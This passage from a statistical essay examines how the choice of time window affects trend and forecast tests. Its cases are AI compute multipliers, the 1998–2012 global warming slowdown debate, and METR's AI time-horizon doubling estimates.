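They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of each measure for 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. They then tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. Both searches put the break at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

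| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date with the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value after the search | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

Jaffe and Sherburn claim a break only for the compute multiplier. Yet an F of 7.2 would have looked convincing to anyone who ignored the search for a break date. Two separate lines have two more coefficients than one line, so with 17 models, a date named in advance, and independent, normally distributed errors, an F of 7.2 has a p-value of about 0.008.

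To get the p-value of 0.12, they used a bootstrap, creating 3,000 artificial series with no break by adding resampled residuals to the single fitted line. They ran the full date search on each series, and about 12% had a largest F of at least 7.2. If they had tested only December 2025 in each artificial series, they would have compared the largest of many real F values with F values from a single date, and the p-value would have been too low.

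A different bootstrap measured the uncertainty in the three-month doubling time. Each of its 1,000 draws resampled the tasks and the runs within each task, recalculated the multipliers, searched for the break date again and fitted a new line after it. The search chose December 2025 in 48% of draws and the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Searching for the date in every draw gave a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date at December 2025 gave a narrower interval, 2.3 to 4.8 months, because that calculation treats an estimated date as known.

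There is strong evidence that the compute multiplier changed, but weaker evidence that it changed suddenly. The residuals from the single line were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which would also happen if progress had accelerated smoothly. The p-value may also be too small. If models released close together tend to fall on the same side of the trend, shuffling their residuals removes that pattern and makes large F values look rarer than they are.

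The lack of a detected break in the performance multiplier is weaker evidence of steady growth than it may seem, because a moderate change in growth rate could easily go undetected with only 17 models. Choosing which measure to report is also a way of searching the data for a result. Jaffe and Sherburn published both measures, but someone could have published only the compute multiplier to report a speed-up, or only the performance multiplier to report steady progress.

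### Fixing the window in advance

A forecaster can avoid searching over windows by writing down the start date, end date, baseline, data source and measure before the observations arrive, along with the gap that would count as a failure. An ordinary 5% test then needs no correction for multiple windows, though it still needs one for autocorrelation.

For a published forecast, the natural start date is the day of publication, since earlier data may have influenced the forecast. The end date also needs a rule, because someone who tests the forecast every year and stops at the first rejection is searching over end dates, even if each test looks reasonable on its own. With independent readings, testing after each of five equal batches of data raises the chance of rejecting a correct forecast from 5% to about 14%.

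A window fixed in advance can still be a bad choice. It may be too short to expose a large error, or end in an unusual year. In Rossi and Inoue's simulations, a test with one prearranged fitting window can miss a predictor that worked for 80 periods. Casini gives the example of a forecasting method that works well from the mid-1980s, fails from 2007 to 2012 and then recovers. If an analyst decides beforehand to compare the average error in the two halves of the record, the good years in the second half can hide the failure, even though a forecaster who had known about it at the time would have wanted to change the method.

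One way to correct for a window chosen after seeing the data is to report every reasonable window. The analyst sets rules for which windows qualify, such as a minimum length and a start date no earlier than the forecast's publication, then shows the result for each. Readers can see whether the verdict holds in all of them or depends on a few dates. When the question is how fast something grew, this is more useful than a single corrected p-value because it gives the whole range of estimates.

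The share of windows that favour a forecast is not the probability that it is right. The windows overlap, as they did with the metal bets, so one unusual stretch of data can affect dozens of them. An analyst who singles out the most extreme window still needs a threshold that allows for the search. The rules for which windows count as reasonable can also be tailored to the data, so it is best to set them before looking. A forecaster can combine the two approaches by naming one main window in advance and reporting the others as a check.

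If every window ends with the latest reading, an error in that reading affects all of them, no matter how many are compared. To check for this, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated their analysis without the two newest models. The share of bootstrap draws with a significant break fell to 82%, compared with at least 91% in all their other checks, and the median doubling time after the break rose from 2.7 to 3.0 months.

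## Global temperature projections and the years 1998 to 2012

A strong El Niño made 1998 the hottest year on record at the time. Temperatures rose slowly for more than a decade afterwards, and around 2009 climate researchers began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming. By the end of 2017, they had published more than 200 peer-reviewed articles about it.

In *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years* (2013), Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers compared observed trends with CMIP5, a coordinated set of climate model simulations from centres around the world, and concluded that the models had warmed significantly more than the Earth had. The mismatch was largest from 1998 to 2012, when the models warmed by 0.21°C per decade on average, about four times the observed rate. In *Revisiting Whether Recent Surface Temperature Trends Agree with the CMIP5 Ensemble* (2016), Lin and Huybers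 dispute this finding, which they call the strongest published claim that the hiatus was statistically significant.

In its *Summary for Policymakers* (2013), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, put the warming trend at 0.05°C per decade for 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12°C per decade for 1951 to 2012. The IPCC also compared 114 model runs with 100 versions of HadCRUT4, a British temperature record. The versions differ slightly to reflect the uncertainty in calculating a global average. For 1998 to 2012, 111 of the 114 runs showed faster warming than every version of the record.

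### Stopped, slowed or behind the projections

People drew three conclusions from these figures: that warming had stopped, that it had slowed, and that it had fallen behind the projections. Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues (2018), in *The 'pause' in global warming in historical context*, point out that much of the research conflated these claims, although each needs its own test. Showing that warming stopped requires testing the trend against zero, and a trend indistinguishable from zero is only weak evidence. Showing that it slowed requires testing the difference between the recent trend and an earlier one, which means choosing a second window. Testing the projections requires comparing the observed trend with the modelled ones and allowing for natural variation in both. These tests can give different answers because warming can continue at its old rate and still fall behind a projection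 of faster warming.

The IPCC's summary warns that trends from short records are very sensitive to their start and end dates, and a footnote gives the trends for three earlier 15-year windows. The table below shows whether zero, the trend since 1951, and the average of the models each fall within the 90% interval for each window.

| Window | Trend, °C per decade | 90% interval | Contains 0? | Contains 0.12? | Contains 0.21? |
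|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2009 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 | no | yes | yes |
| 1996–2010 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 | no | yes | yes |
| 1997–2011 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.18 | yes | yes | no |
| 1998–2012 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | yes | yes | no |

Moving the window from 1996–2010 to 1997–2011 halves the trend and reverses two of the three verdicts. The warming is no longer significant or compatible with the models' average. The last column is only a rough check because it compares every window with 0.21, the models' average for 1998 to 2012, and the averages for the other windows would be slightly different. It also leaves out the spread between model runs.

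The hot year near the start explains part of the difference. In a 15-year window, a first reading that is 0.2°C too high lowers the fitted trend by 0.05°C per decade, which is as large as the whole observed trend for 1998 to 2012. A different window can just as easily make warming look faster than projected. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against climate science, the surface warmed nearly 50% faster from 1992 to 2006 than the average of the models. Judged on that window, the projections would have seemed too low.

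### Tests for a halt

Rajaratnam and colleagues (2015), cited by Lin and Huybers, tested NASA's temperature record up to 2013 for both a halt and a slowdown in warming. For the halt, the null hypothesis was a zero trend from 1998 to 2013. An ordinary regression gave a p-value of 0.10, a first-order correction for autocorrelation gave 0.075, and a block bootstrap gave 0.019. The p-value was 0.005 with a start in 1999 and 0.017 with a start in 2000. Rajaratnam and colleagues concluded that the evidence against a halt was overwhelming.

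That claim is too strong for the 1998 window. Allowing for autocorrelation usually makes a trend less significant, but here it made the trend more significant. The lowest p-value also came from the block bootstrap, which performed worst in the smallest samples when Poppick and colleagues compared five methods. The later start years support the conclusion better, because a halt in warming that disappears when the window starts one year later is probably due largely to the heat of 1998.

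They also tested whether temperatures after 1998 were, on average, different from the temperature in 1998, and the result depended on the baseline. They found that temperatures had fallen when they used the measured value for 1998, but had risen when they took the 1998 value from a line fitted to 1950–1997.

Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, asked how many years of data it takes to rule out a zero trend, and whether it took unusually long during the supposed pause. They tested every window of 3 to 25 years ending between 1989 and 2016. In the slowest part of the record, an analyst needed about 17 years of data, about as many as in an earlier slow period. Most papers on the pause looked at shorter periods, with a median of 15 years, so they would often have failed to find significant warming even if the underlying rate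 had never changed.

### Tests for a slowdown

Rajaratnam and colleagues also compared the trend for 1998–2013 with the trend for 1950–1997. The p-value was 0.21 with an ordinary regression and 0.32 with a block bootstrap. Ranking the recent trend among all the 16-year trends between 1950 and 1997 gave a p-value of 0.39. They concluded that the rate of warming was not appreciably different, but a test on 16 years of data can easily miss a moderate slowdown.

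The choice of 1950 also helped to produce this result. In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (2016), Fyfe and colleagues replied to the critics of the hiatus. According to Risbey and colleagues, Fyfe's group argued that the slowdown had a sound scientific basis and that a baseline period should start in 1972, no earlier. The trend for 2001 to 2014 was significantly lower than the warming rate since 1972.

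Fyfe makes a good point about the baseline. Temperatures rose more slowly before about 1970, so the average warming rate is lower if it is calculated from 1950, and recent warming looks more normal by comparison. The baseline also matters for the IPCC's figures, because the interval for 1998 to 2012 contains the rate since 1951 (0.12°C per decade) but would exclude any baseline rate above 0.15°C. Risbey and colleagues accept the argument. They searched five temperature records for changes in trend, found that the latest change in each was near 1970, and started their own baseline there.

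They still found little evidence of a slowdown because of two other choices. One is how to fit the recent trend. A separate line fitted to 1998–2012 can start at any temperature. In HadCRUT3, the version of the British record in use until 2012, the line for 1970–1998 ends well below the start of the next line. Taken literally, the two lines mean that the temperature jumped suddenly in 1998 and then barely rose. If an analyst makes the lines meet in 1998, the trend after 1998 is at least 0.1°C per decade in every record, whichever year the window ends.

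Joining the trend lines also assumes that temperatures did not jump between the periods. If they did jump around 1998, a joined line counts part of the jump as later warming. Risbey and colleagues answer that a jump needs a physical explanation, and that papers reporting a pause rarely gave one or even mentioned that their trend lines implied a jump.

The other choice is whether to correct for picking the period after seeing the data. Published start dates for the supposed pause ran from 1995 to 2004, usually with no statistical justification, and researchers chose the periods because warming looked slow in them. Risbey and colleagues asked how often a trend that weak would appear anywhere in a record with steady warming. They generated 1,000 artificial records by adding random variation of the observed size to the trend from about 1970 to the start of each supposed pause. They counted how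 many records contained at least one window of the same length as the pause with a weaker trend than the observed one.

With separate trend lines and the HadCRUT data available at the time, a few windows of 13, 14 and 16 years fell to 4% or 5%. With the HadCRUT data available in 2017, no window fell below 8%. With joined lines, none fell below 10%, even in the older data. NASA's record showed nothing unusual with any of these choices. A researcher could therefore find weak evidence of a slowdown in one record, using one way of fitting the trend and a handful of windows.

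A slowdown can be real without being statistically unusual, and this is the best argument for Fyfe's side. The Grantham Institute's *The slowdown in global mean surface temperature rise*, a briefing on the IPCC report, gives the IPCC's explanation that roughly half of the slower trend came from natural variation in the ocean and atmosphere. The rest came from weaker external heating, because the sun was in the declining phase of its cycle and several small volcanic eruptions had occurred. If that is right, warming slowed for identifiable physical reasons, even though the change was too small and too short for a test on temperatures alone to distinguish it from chance. The slowdown would still not be evidence that greenhouse gases had stopped warming the planet, or that the slower rate would last.

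### Tests against the projections

Comparing observed temperatures with the average of many model runs can mislead, because averaging removes the natural variation in each run. The real climate has only one history, with its own sequence of El Niños, so it should look like a single run. Meehl, Teng and Arblaster report in *Climate model simulations of the observed early-2000s hiatus of global warming* (2014) that several individual runs show a slowdown, although the average of the models does not. In those runs, a slow natural cycle in the Pacific happened to be in the same phase as the real one.

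Lin and Huybers repeated the 2013 test by Fyfe and colleagues with 108 runs from 38 models and changed two of its features. They first changed how to measure the gap. Fyfe and colleagues had used ordinary trends, which are sensitive to the start year. Lin and Huybers subtracted the models' average from the observed temperature each year, averaged this difference over all the years up to the start of the window, and fitted a line that had to begin at that average. For a window of L years with independent errors of variance σ², the variance of this pinned slope is

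6σ² / (L(L − 1)(2L − 1)).

Over 15 years, the variance of the pinned slope is 0.28 times that of an ordinary slope, or about 0.35 times after allowing for autocorrelation and uncertainty in the starting value. The pinned slope varies less because decades of earlier data fix its starting point. For windows ending in 2014, the ordinary trend in the gap was −0.17°C per decade from 1998, −0.13 from 2000 and −0.19 from 2002. The pinned trend changed more smoothly with the start year, at −0.14, −0.17 and −0.21.

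The other change concerned how much variation to allow. One of the two methods in the 2013 paper measured how far runs of the same model differ from each other. Lin and Huybers measured how far runs differ across all the models, which is a wider range because the models also differ in their physics. They then tested 15-year windows starting in each year from 1970 to 2000, with these results at the 10% level:

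| Line fitted to the gap | Start years rejected, using variation within one model | Start years rejected, using variation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1992, 1998, 1999, 2000 | none, though 1998 comes close |
| Pinned | 1998 to 2000 | none |

Lin and Huybers credit both changes for their result, but the table shows that the allowance for variation accounts for most of it. With the pinned line and the narrower allowance, the test still rejects the models in the windows at the centre of the dispute. It never rejects them with the wider allowance, even with the ordinary line.

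The right allowance depends on the forecast being tested. If the forecast is the average of the models, the allowance should cover only natural variation, not disagreement between models. If the forecast is that the real climate will fall somewhere within the range of the models, the allowance should cover both. The second forecast is easier to pass, and it gets easier the more the models disagree. Lin and Huybers also found that the runs that matched the global trend had the wrong regional pattern. In the eastern equatorial Pacific, every run showed more warming than was observed.

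Lewandowsky and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the paper by Risbey and colleagues, explicitly corrected for the choice of period when they tested the projections. They subtracted the average of the climate models from the observed temperatures for 1880 to 2016 and treated the remainder as natural variation. They then built a statistical model of this variation, including its autocorrelation, and used the model to generate 1,000 artificial histories. For each end year from 2007 to 2016, they tested every window of at least ten years that began in 1998 or later, using the temperature data and projections available at the time.

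Without the correction, the researchers compared each observed trend with artificial trends for the same dates, and the observations fell significantly below the projections in windows ending around 2011 to 2013. With the correction, they compared each observed trend with the artificial trends for all windows of the same length since about 1970, and found no significant gap in any year. Of the 50 articles they examined on the mismatch between models and observations, 31 used a period that ended in 2011, 2012 or 2013.

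They also measured how often an uncorrected test gives a false alarm. They treated one artificial history as the real record, picked the 15-year period with the slowest warming, and compared its trend with those of the other histories over the same dates. Although the same process generated all the histories, a 5% test gave a false alarm in nearly half of the trials. The simulation closely matched what researchers had done, because 54% of the trends in the articles were the lowest for their length since modern warming began.

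The method may make the models too hard to reject. If the models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases, the difference between models and observations contains that error as well as natural variation. Some of the error then enters the artificial histories as if it were natural and widens their range. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of natural variation includes such errors. Correcting for the choice of period also means that a real mismatch has to be larger to be detected.

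### Revised temperatures and revised projections

The temperature record changed during the dispute. In early 2012, an analyst using HadCRUT3 would have found slight cooling since 1998, but could have found warming later that year by switching to its successor, HadCRUT4. The revision raised the trend by about 0.05°C per decade, as much as the entire trend the IPCC reported for 1998 to 2012.

Two problems had made recent warming look too slow. HadCRUT left out much of the Arctic, which was warming faster than the rest of the planet. Ocean measurements were also shifting from ships to buoys, which introduced a cool bias. HadCRUT4 corrected for only part of this bias, and the American records corrected for it in 2015.

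Lin and Huybers report that for 2000 to 2014, the 100 versions of HadCRUT4 give an average trend of 0.076°C per decade, with a standard deviation of only 0.006. One proposed buoy correction gives 0.116, higher than any of the 100 versions. Either that correction was too large or the versions greatly understated the uncertainty. If they understated it, the IPCC's count of 111 runs out of 114 was less decisive than it looked.

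Researchers also found problems in the comparison with models. Observers measure air temperature over land and water temperature at sea, but most studies had used the models' air temperature everywhere. Treating the models the same way as the observations removed about a quarter of the gap for 2009 to 2013. The modellers had also assumed a stronger sun and less volcanic cooling than occurred. With all these corrections, Lewandowsky and colleagues found no discernible gap between models and observations.

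These corrections mostly came after people had noticed the gap, so researchers may have looked harder for errors that would close it. But the evidence for the temperature corrections is good. Researchers had described both the missing Arctic data and the buoy bias by 2008, before most of the papers on the pause, and several groups using different methods reached similar estimates for the Arctic.

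Updating the assumptions about the sun and volcanoes also changes what the comparison tests. The updated comparison is the right way to check whether a model responds correctly to a given amount of heating. But people who relied on the original projection were also relying on its assumptions, and it was too warm partly because those were wrong. The models can therefore pass the updated comparison even if the published forecast was somewhat too high.

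### The claimed surge in warming

Record heat in 2023 led to the opposite claim, that global warming had sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records from 1850 to 2023 for breakpoints. In most of the records, they found no change in the warming rate after the 1970s, even with 2023 as the final year.

They also calculated that the warming rate would need to have increased by at least 55% for their method to detect a surge. An increase from 0.20°C to 0.30°C per decade would be a serious acceleration, but the method would probably miss it. The "yet" in the title is therefore important, because the result reflects the length of the record as much as the climate.

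Reducing the scatter around the trend can make a smaller change detectable. Foster and Rahmstorf, who both co-wrote Risbey and colleagues' paper on the pause, did this in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2025) by subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun from global temperature. In the adjusted data, the Earth warmed significantly faster after 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

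This doesn't contradict Beaulieu and colleagues, who tested the unadjusted temperatures. The adjustment removes some of the extra heat that another El Niño added in 2023 and 2024, close to the end of the window. The case for a surge therefore depends on how well the adjustment separates natural variation from lasting warming, and still rests on only about ten years of data.

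## METR's time horizons measured from 2019, 2023 and 2024

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks AI models can complete. Its record starts with GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 it reported that this length had doubled about every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If these rates continued for a year, the slowest would multiply task length by 3.6 and the fastest by 17.

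### How METR estimates a time horizon

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals are timed on most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If there is no reliable time, an expert estimates one. An AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

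The model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

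A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it works alone. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for models that set a new record, and fits a straight line.

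### One record, three doubling times

In the January 2026 update, METR also added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR reported them.

| Fit starts in | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
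| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

These figures are based on few models. METR had horizons for 33 models on the older suite, including 17 record-setters, and for 14 on the newer one, including 11 record-setters. It doesn't give a separate count for each starting date, but two versions of GPT-4 date from 2023, which leaves about nine record-setters for the newer fit from 2024. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the newer fit from 2019 uses their old values.

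All the fits end at the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If its measured time horizon is too high, the shortest window, which starts in 2024, will give the shortest doubling time. A real speed-up in 2024 would also produce this pattern, and so would a curve that had been steepening since 2019.

On the older task suite, the doubling time fitted from 2019 falls within the interval for the fit from 2023, so the difference between the two could be chance. On the newer suite it falls outside the interval, and the difference looks real. This is only a rough check, because the two fits share most of their models and people chose the starting years after seeing the record.

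Much of the change comes from the start of the window. The newer tasks lowered the estimated horizon of the first GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes. A line through only these two models has a doubling time of 172 days with the old values and 151 days with the new ones. Replacing only the GPT-4 value gives 155 days. The apparent acceleration since 2023 is therefore partly due to the lower estimate for GPT-4.

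The end date also affects the estimate. In August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Five months later, METR's fit from 2024 onward on the same older suite gave 109 days. It used one line for both years and included models released in the autumn.

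*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But it forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. If that is right, the fit from 2024 reflects a temporary burst, and the longer windows are better guides to later years.

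The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, similarly revised its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate gives eightfold growth and the second about 34-fold. The revised figure is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. This agreement is some evidence that recent progress has been faster than the trend from 2019, but METR's suite also contains cyber tasks, so the two estimates partly measure the same skill.

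### Testing the March 2025 forecast

In its first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, METR found a doubling time of 207 days and extended the trend several years ahead. METR's January 2026 values allow a test of that forecast. The arithmetic here is the author's, not METR's.

The baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. The forecast horizon for a later date is 60 × 2^(days/207) minutes, where "days" is the number of days since that release. The pace multiplier is measured in doublings.

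| Model and release date | Forecast, minutes | Observed, minutes | 95% interval | Forecast within interval? | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 71 | 121 | 74–201 | no | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 80 | 101 | 58–170 | yes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 104 | 214 | 117–480 | no | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 150 | 320 | 170–729 | no | 1.8 |

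The forecast narrowly fails in April, is consistent in May, and fails again in August and November. It is also consistent in May when tested against o3, which still held the record, because the forecast had risen from 71 to 80 minutes by then and fell within o3's interval.

Moving the baseline to o3 reverses the later verdicts. Starting from o3's time horizon of 121 minutes on 16 April, the forecast is 177 minutes for GPT-5's release and 254 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's, both inside the observed intervals. The November pace multiplier falls from 1.8 to 1.3 because o3 was already well above the forecast line.

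The table treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes as exact, but METR's interval for it is 32 to 106 minutes. Extrapolating that interval to November gives a forecast of 80 to 264 minutes, which overlaps the observed interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

Checking whether the ranges overlap is a lenient test, so combining the two errors is better. The upper end of the starting interval is 1.77 times its estimate, and the lower end of the November interval is its estimate divided by 1.88. Adding the squares of the logarithms of these two factors, taking the square root and converting back gives an allowed gap of a factor of 2.34. The observed gap is 320/150, or 2.14, so the November rejection no longer holds. The April and August rejections no longer hold either.

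This calculation assumes the errors in the two horizons are independent. They probably aren't, because the two models share many test tasks. A correlation of about 0.2 between the errors is enough to restore the November rejection.

The forecast does better on the older suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts at 56 minutes there, and the forecasts for the four dates are 66, 75, 97 and 140 minutes. All four fall within the older intervals, even if we treat the starting value as exact. GPT-5's estimate was much lower on that suite, at 138 minutes instead of 214. For Claude Opus 4.5, the main difference is that the older estimate was less precise, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The newer suite has more long tasks, which made it possible to reject a forecast that the older measurement was too imprecise to test.

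Measurements from 2026 count more heavily against the forecast. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, has a horizon of 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1. The forecast for mid-April is 4.0 hours starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6.8 hours starting from o3. Both fail even after allowing for error in the starting values, though the one from o3 fails only narrowly.

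The choice of model still matters in 2026. The forecast was for the frontier, and GPT-5.4, released in March, did not hold the record. Its horizon was 5.7 hours, with an interval of 3.1 to 12.8, so the forecast would have looked consistent from either baseline if tested on that model.

The April measurement does little to separate the three newer doubling times from January. Starting from 4.9 hours, the value for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same file, they predict 8.1, 10.4 and 14.9 hours for mid-April. The 8.1-hour prediction falls just outside the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, but is consistent with it once the error in the starting value is included. After nearly five months, the measurements were enough to reject a forecast from early 2025 but not to show which of the three much newer ones was best.

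### The March correction and the few long tasks

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. The calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, so all the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task for a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, and at a shorter task for a weak one. The mistake therefore made the time horizons too long for recent models and too short for early ones, so growth looked too fast.

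The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to about 294, and the lower end of its interval fell from 170 minutes to about 162. The forecast of 150 minutes still fails if the starting value of 60 minutes is exact, but it would pass if that value were 65 minutes.

The doubling time since 2023 hardly changed. The file that Metavert read in October gives about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, compared with 131 days in January. The later fit also includes new models, whose fast progress may have offset the correction.

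Horizon estimates for strong models are also sensitive to results on very easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a task that takes people a few seconds. If a model sometimes fails such a task, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

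Few long tasks constrain the other end of the curve. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. As of January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest.

Removing the tasks whose details are public, about 15% of the suite, cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The scores seem legitimate, but a handful of tasks added almost five hours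 to what was then the record horizon.

### What METR's intervals cover

To calculate an interval, METR resamples the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite and in how individual attempts turned out. It often extends a factor of two in both directions. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Most of the alternative calculations it tried gave results within the intervals.

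Repeated attempts by a model at the same task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about 60% of the combinations of model and task would have had only passes or only failures if attempts were independent. The actual share was 83%. METR's intervals largely allow for this because METR resamples whole tasks as well as attempts when calculating them.

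The intervals leave out errors in the human completion times. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the method is very uncertain. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 would change little, so the correction would also lengthen the doubling time.

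The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about the shape of the success curve. For recent models, other reasonable shapes reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The software that runs the tests can also affect the estimates. On the older tasks, changing it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, although METR attributes part of such differences to random variation between runs.

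The January intervals for the doubling times have the same limits, because they come from resampling tasks and attempts while keeping the list of models fixed. They don't account for the chance that a company released an unusually strong model near the end of the window, or for an analyst choosing the starting date after looking at the chart.

### Whether growth is exponential

Horizons have a constant doubling time only if they grow exponentially. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) tested this assumption with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss applied it to AI models and tasks, allowing tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty, and tried four ways that ability could change over time.

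The linear version corresponds to exponential growth in horizons. The quadratic version accelerates, the power-law version can speed up or slow down, and the saturating version approaches a ceiling. All four fit the newer suite about equally well, but they lead to very different dates for when an AI model will succeed at half of all tasks of a given length:

| Shape | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
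|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss links the 125-year threshold to a forecast of when AI could automate programming, made by AI Futures, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The 95% intervals for reaching the threshold are also wide, at June 2031 to October 2033 for the linear version and July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic one. They would be wider if Moss had allowed for errors in the human times.

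The linear version has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This matches METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, as expected, because the newer suite has no models from before 2023. A METR researcher replied that some of the other shapes would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. Moss then repeated the analysis with the older models included and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well. But the longer record had a visible bend that none of the smooth curves followed closely. Moss had considered a line with a breakpoint around the release of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, but did not fit one.

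Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Equally long tasks vary in difficulty, so a model may pass 80% of its attempts at a one-hour task of average difficulty but do much worse across all one-hour tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss calculated 0.8 minutes.

People who work with METR objected that its curve already reflects much of this variation because it uses all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. Moss accepted that the post had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who had built a similar model for METR found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The tenfold claim is therefore weak, but the disagreement shows how uncertain the 80% horizon is, which matters for surveys that ask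 people to forecast it.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that growth is slowing. It fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, is 6 June 2025. METR had ruled out a near-term plateau partly because its own sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future.

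METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a model with twice the predicted horizon counts the same in 2019 as in 2025. Ge and colleagues instead minimise squared errors in minutes. A ten-minute error is small for a model with a three-hour horizon, but the curve can't miss an early model, with a horizon of seconds, by that much unless the whole curve is too high. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last year or two, although the data begin in 2019. Its average squared error is 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to a line fitted to logarithms.

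The simple sigmoid failed quickly as a forecast. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's older values were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 for GPT-5 in August, so the ceiling must be roughly 190 to 280 minutes, which is less than five hours. Metavert lists 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.4 for Claude Mythos Preview, and the lower ends of their intervals are 5.3 and 8.5 hours. The task suite changed in between, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon differed by only 11% between the two suites.

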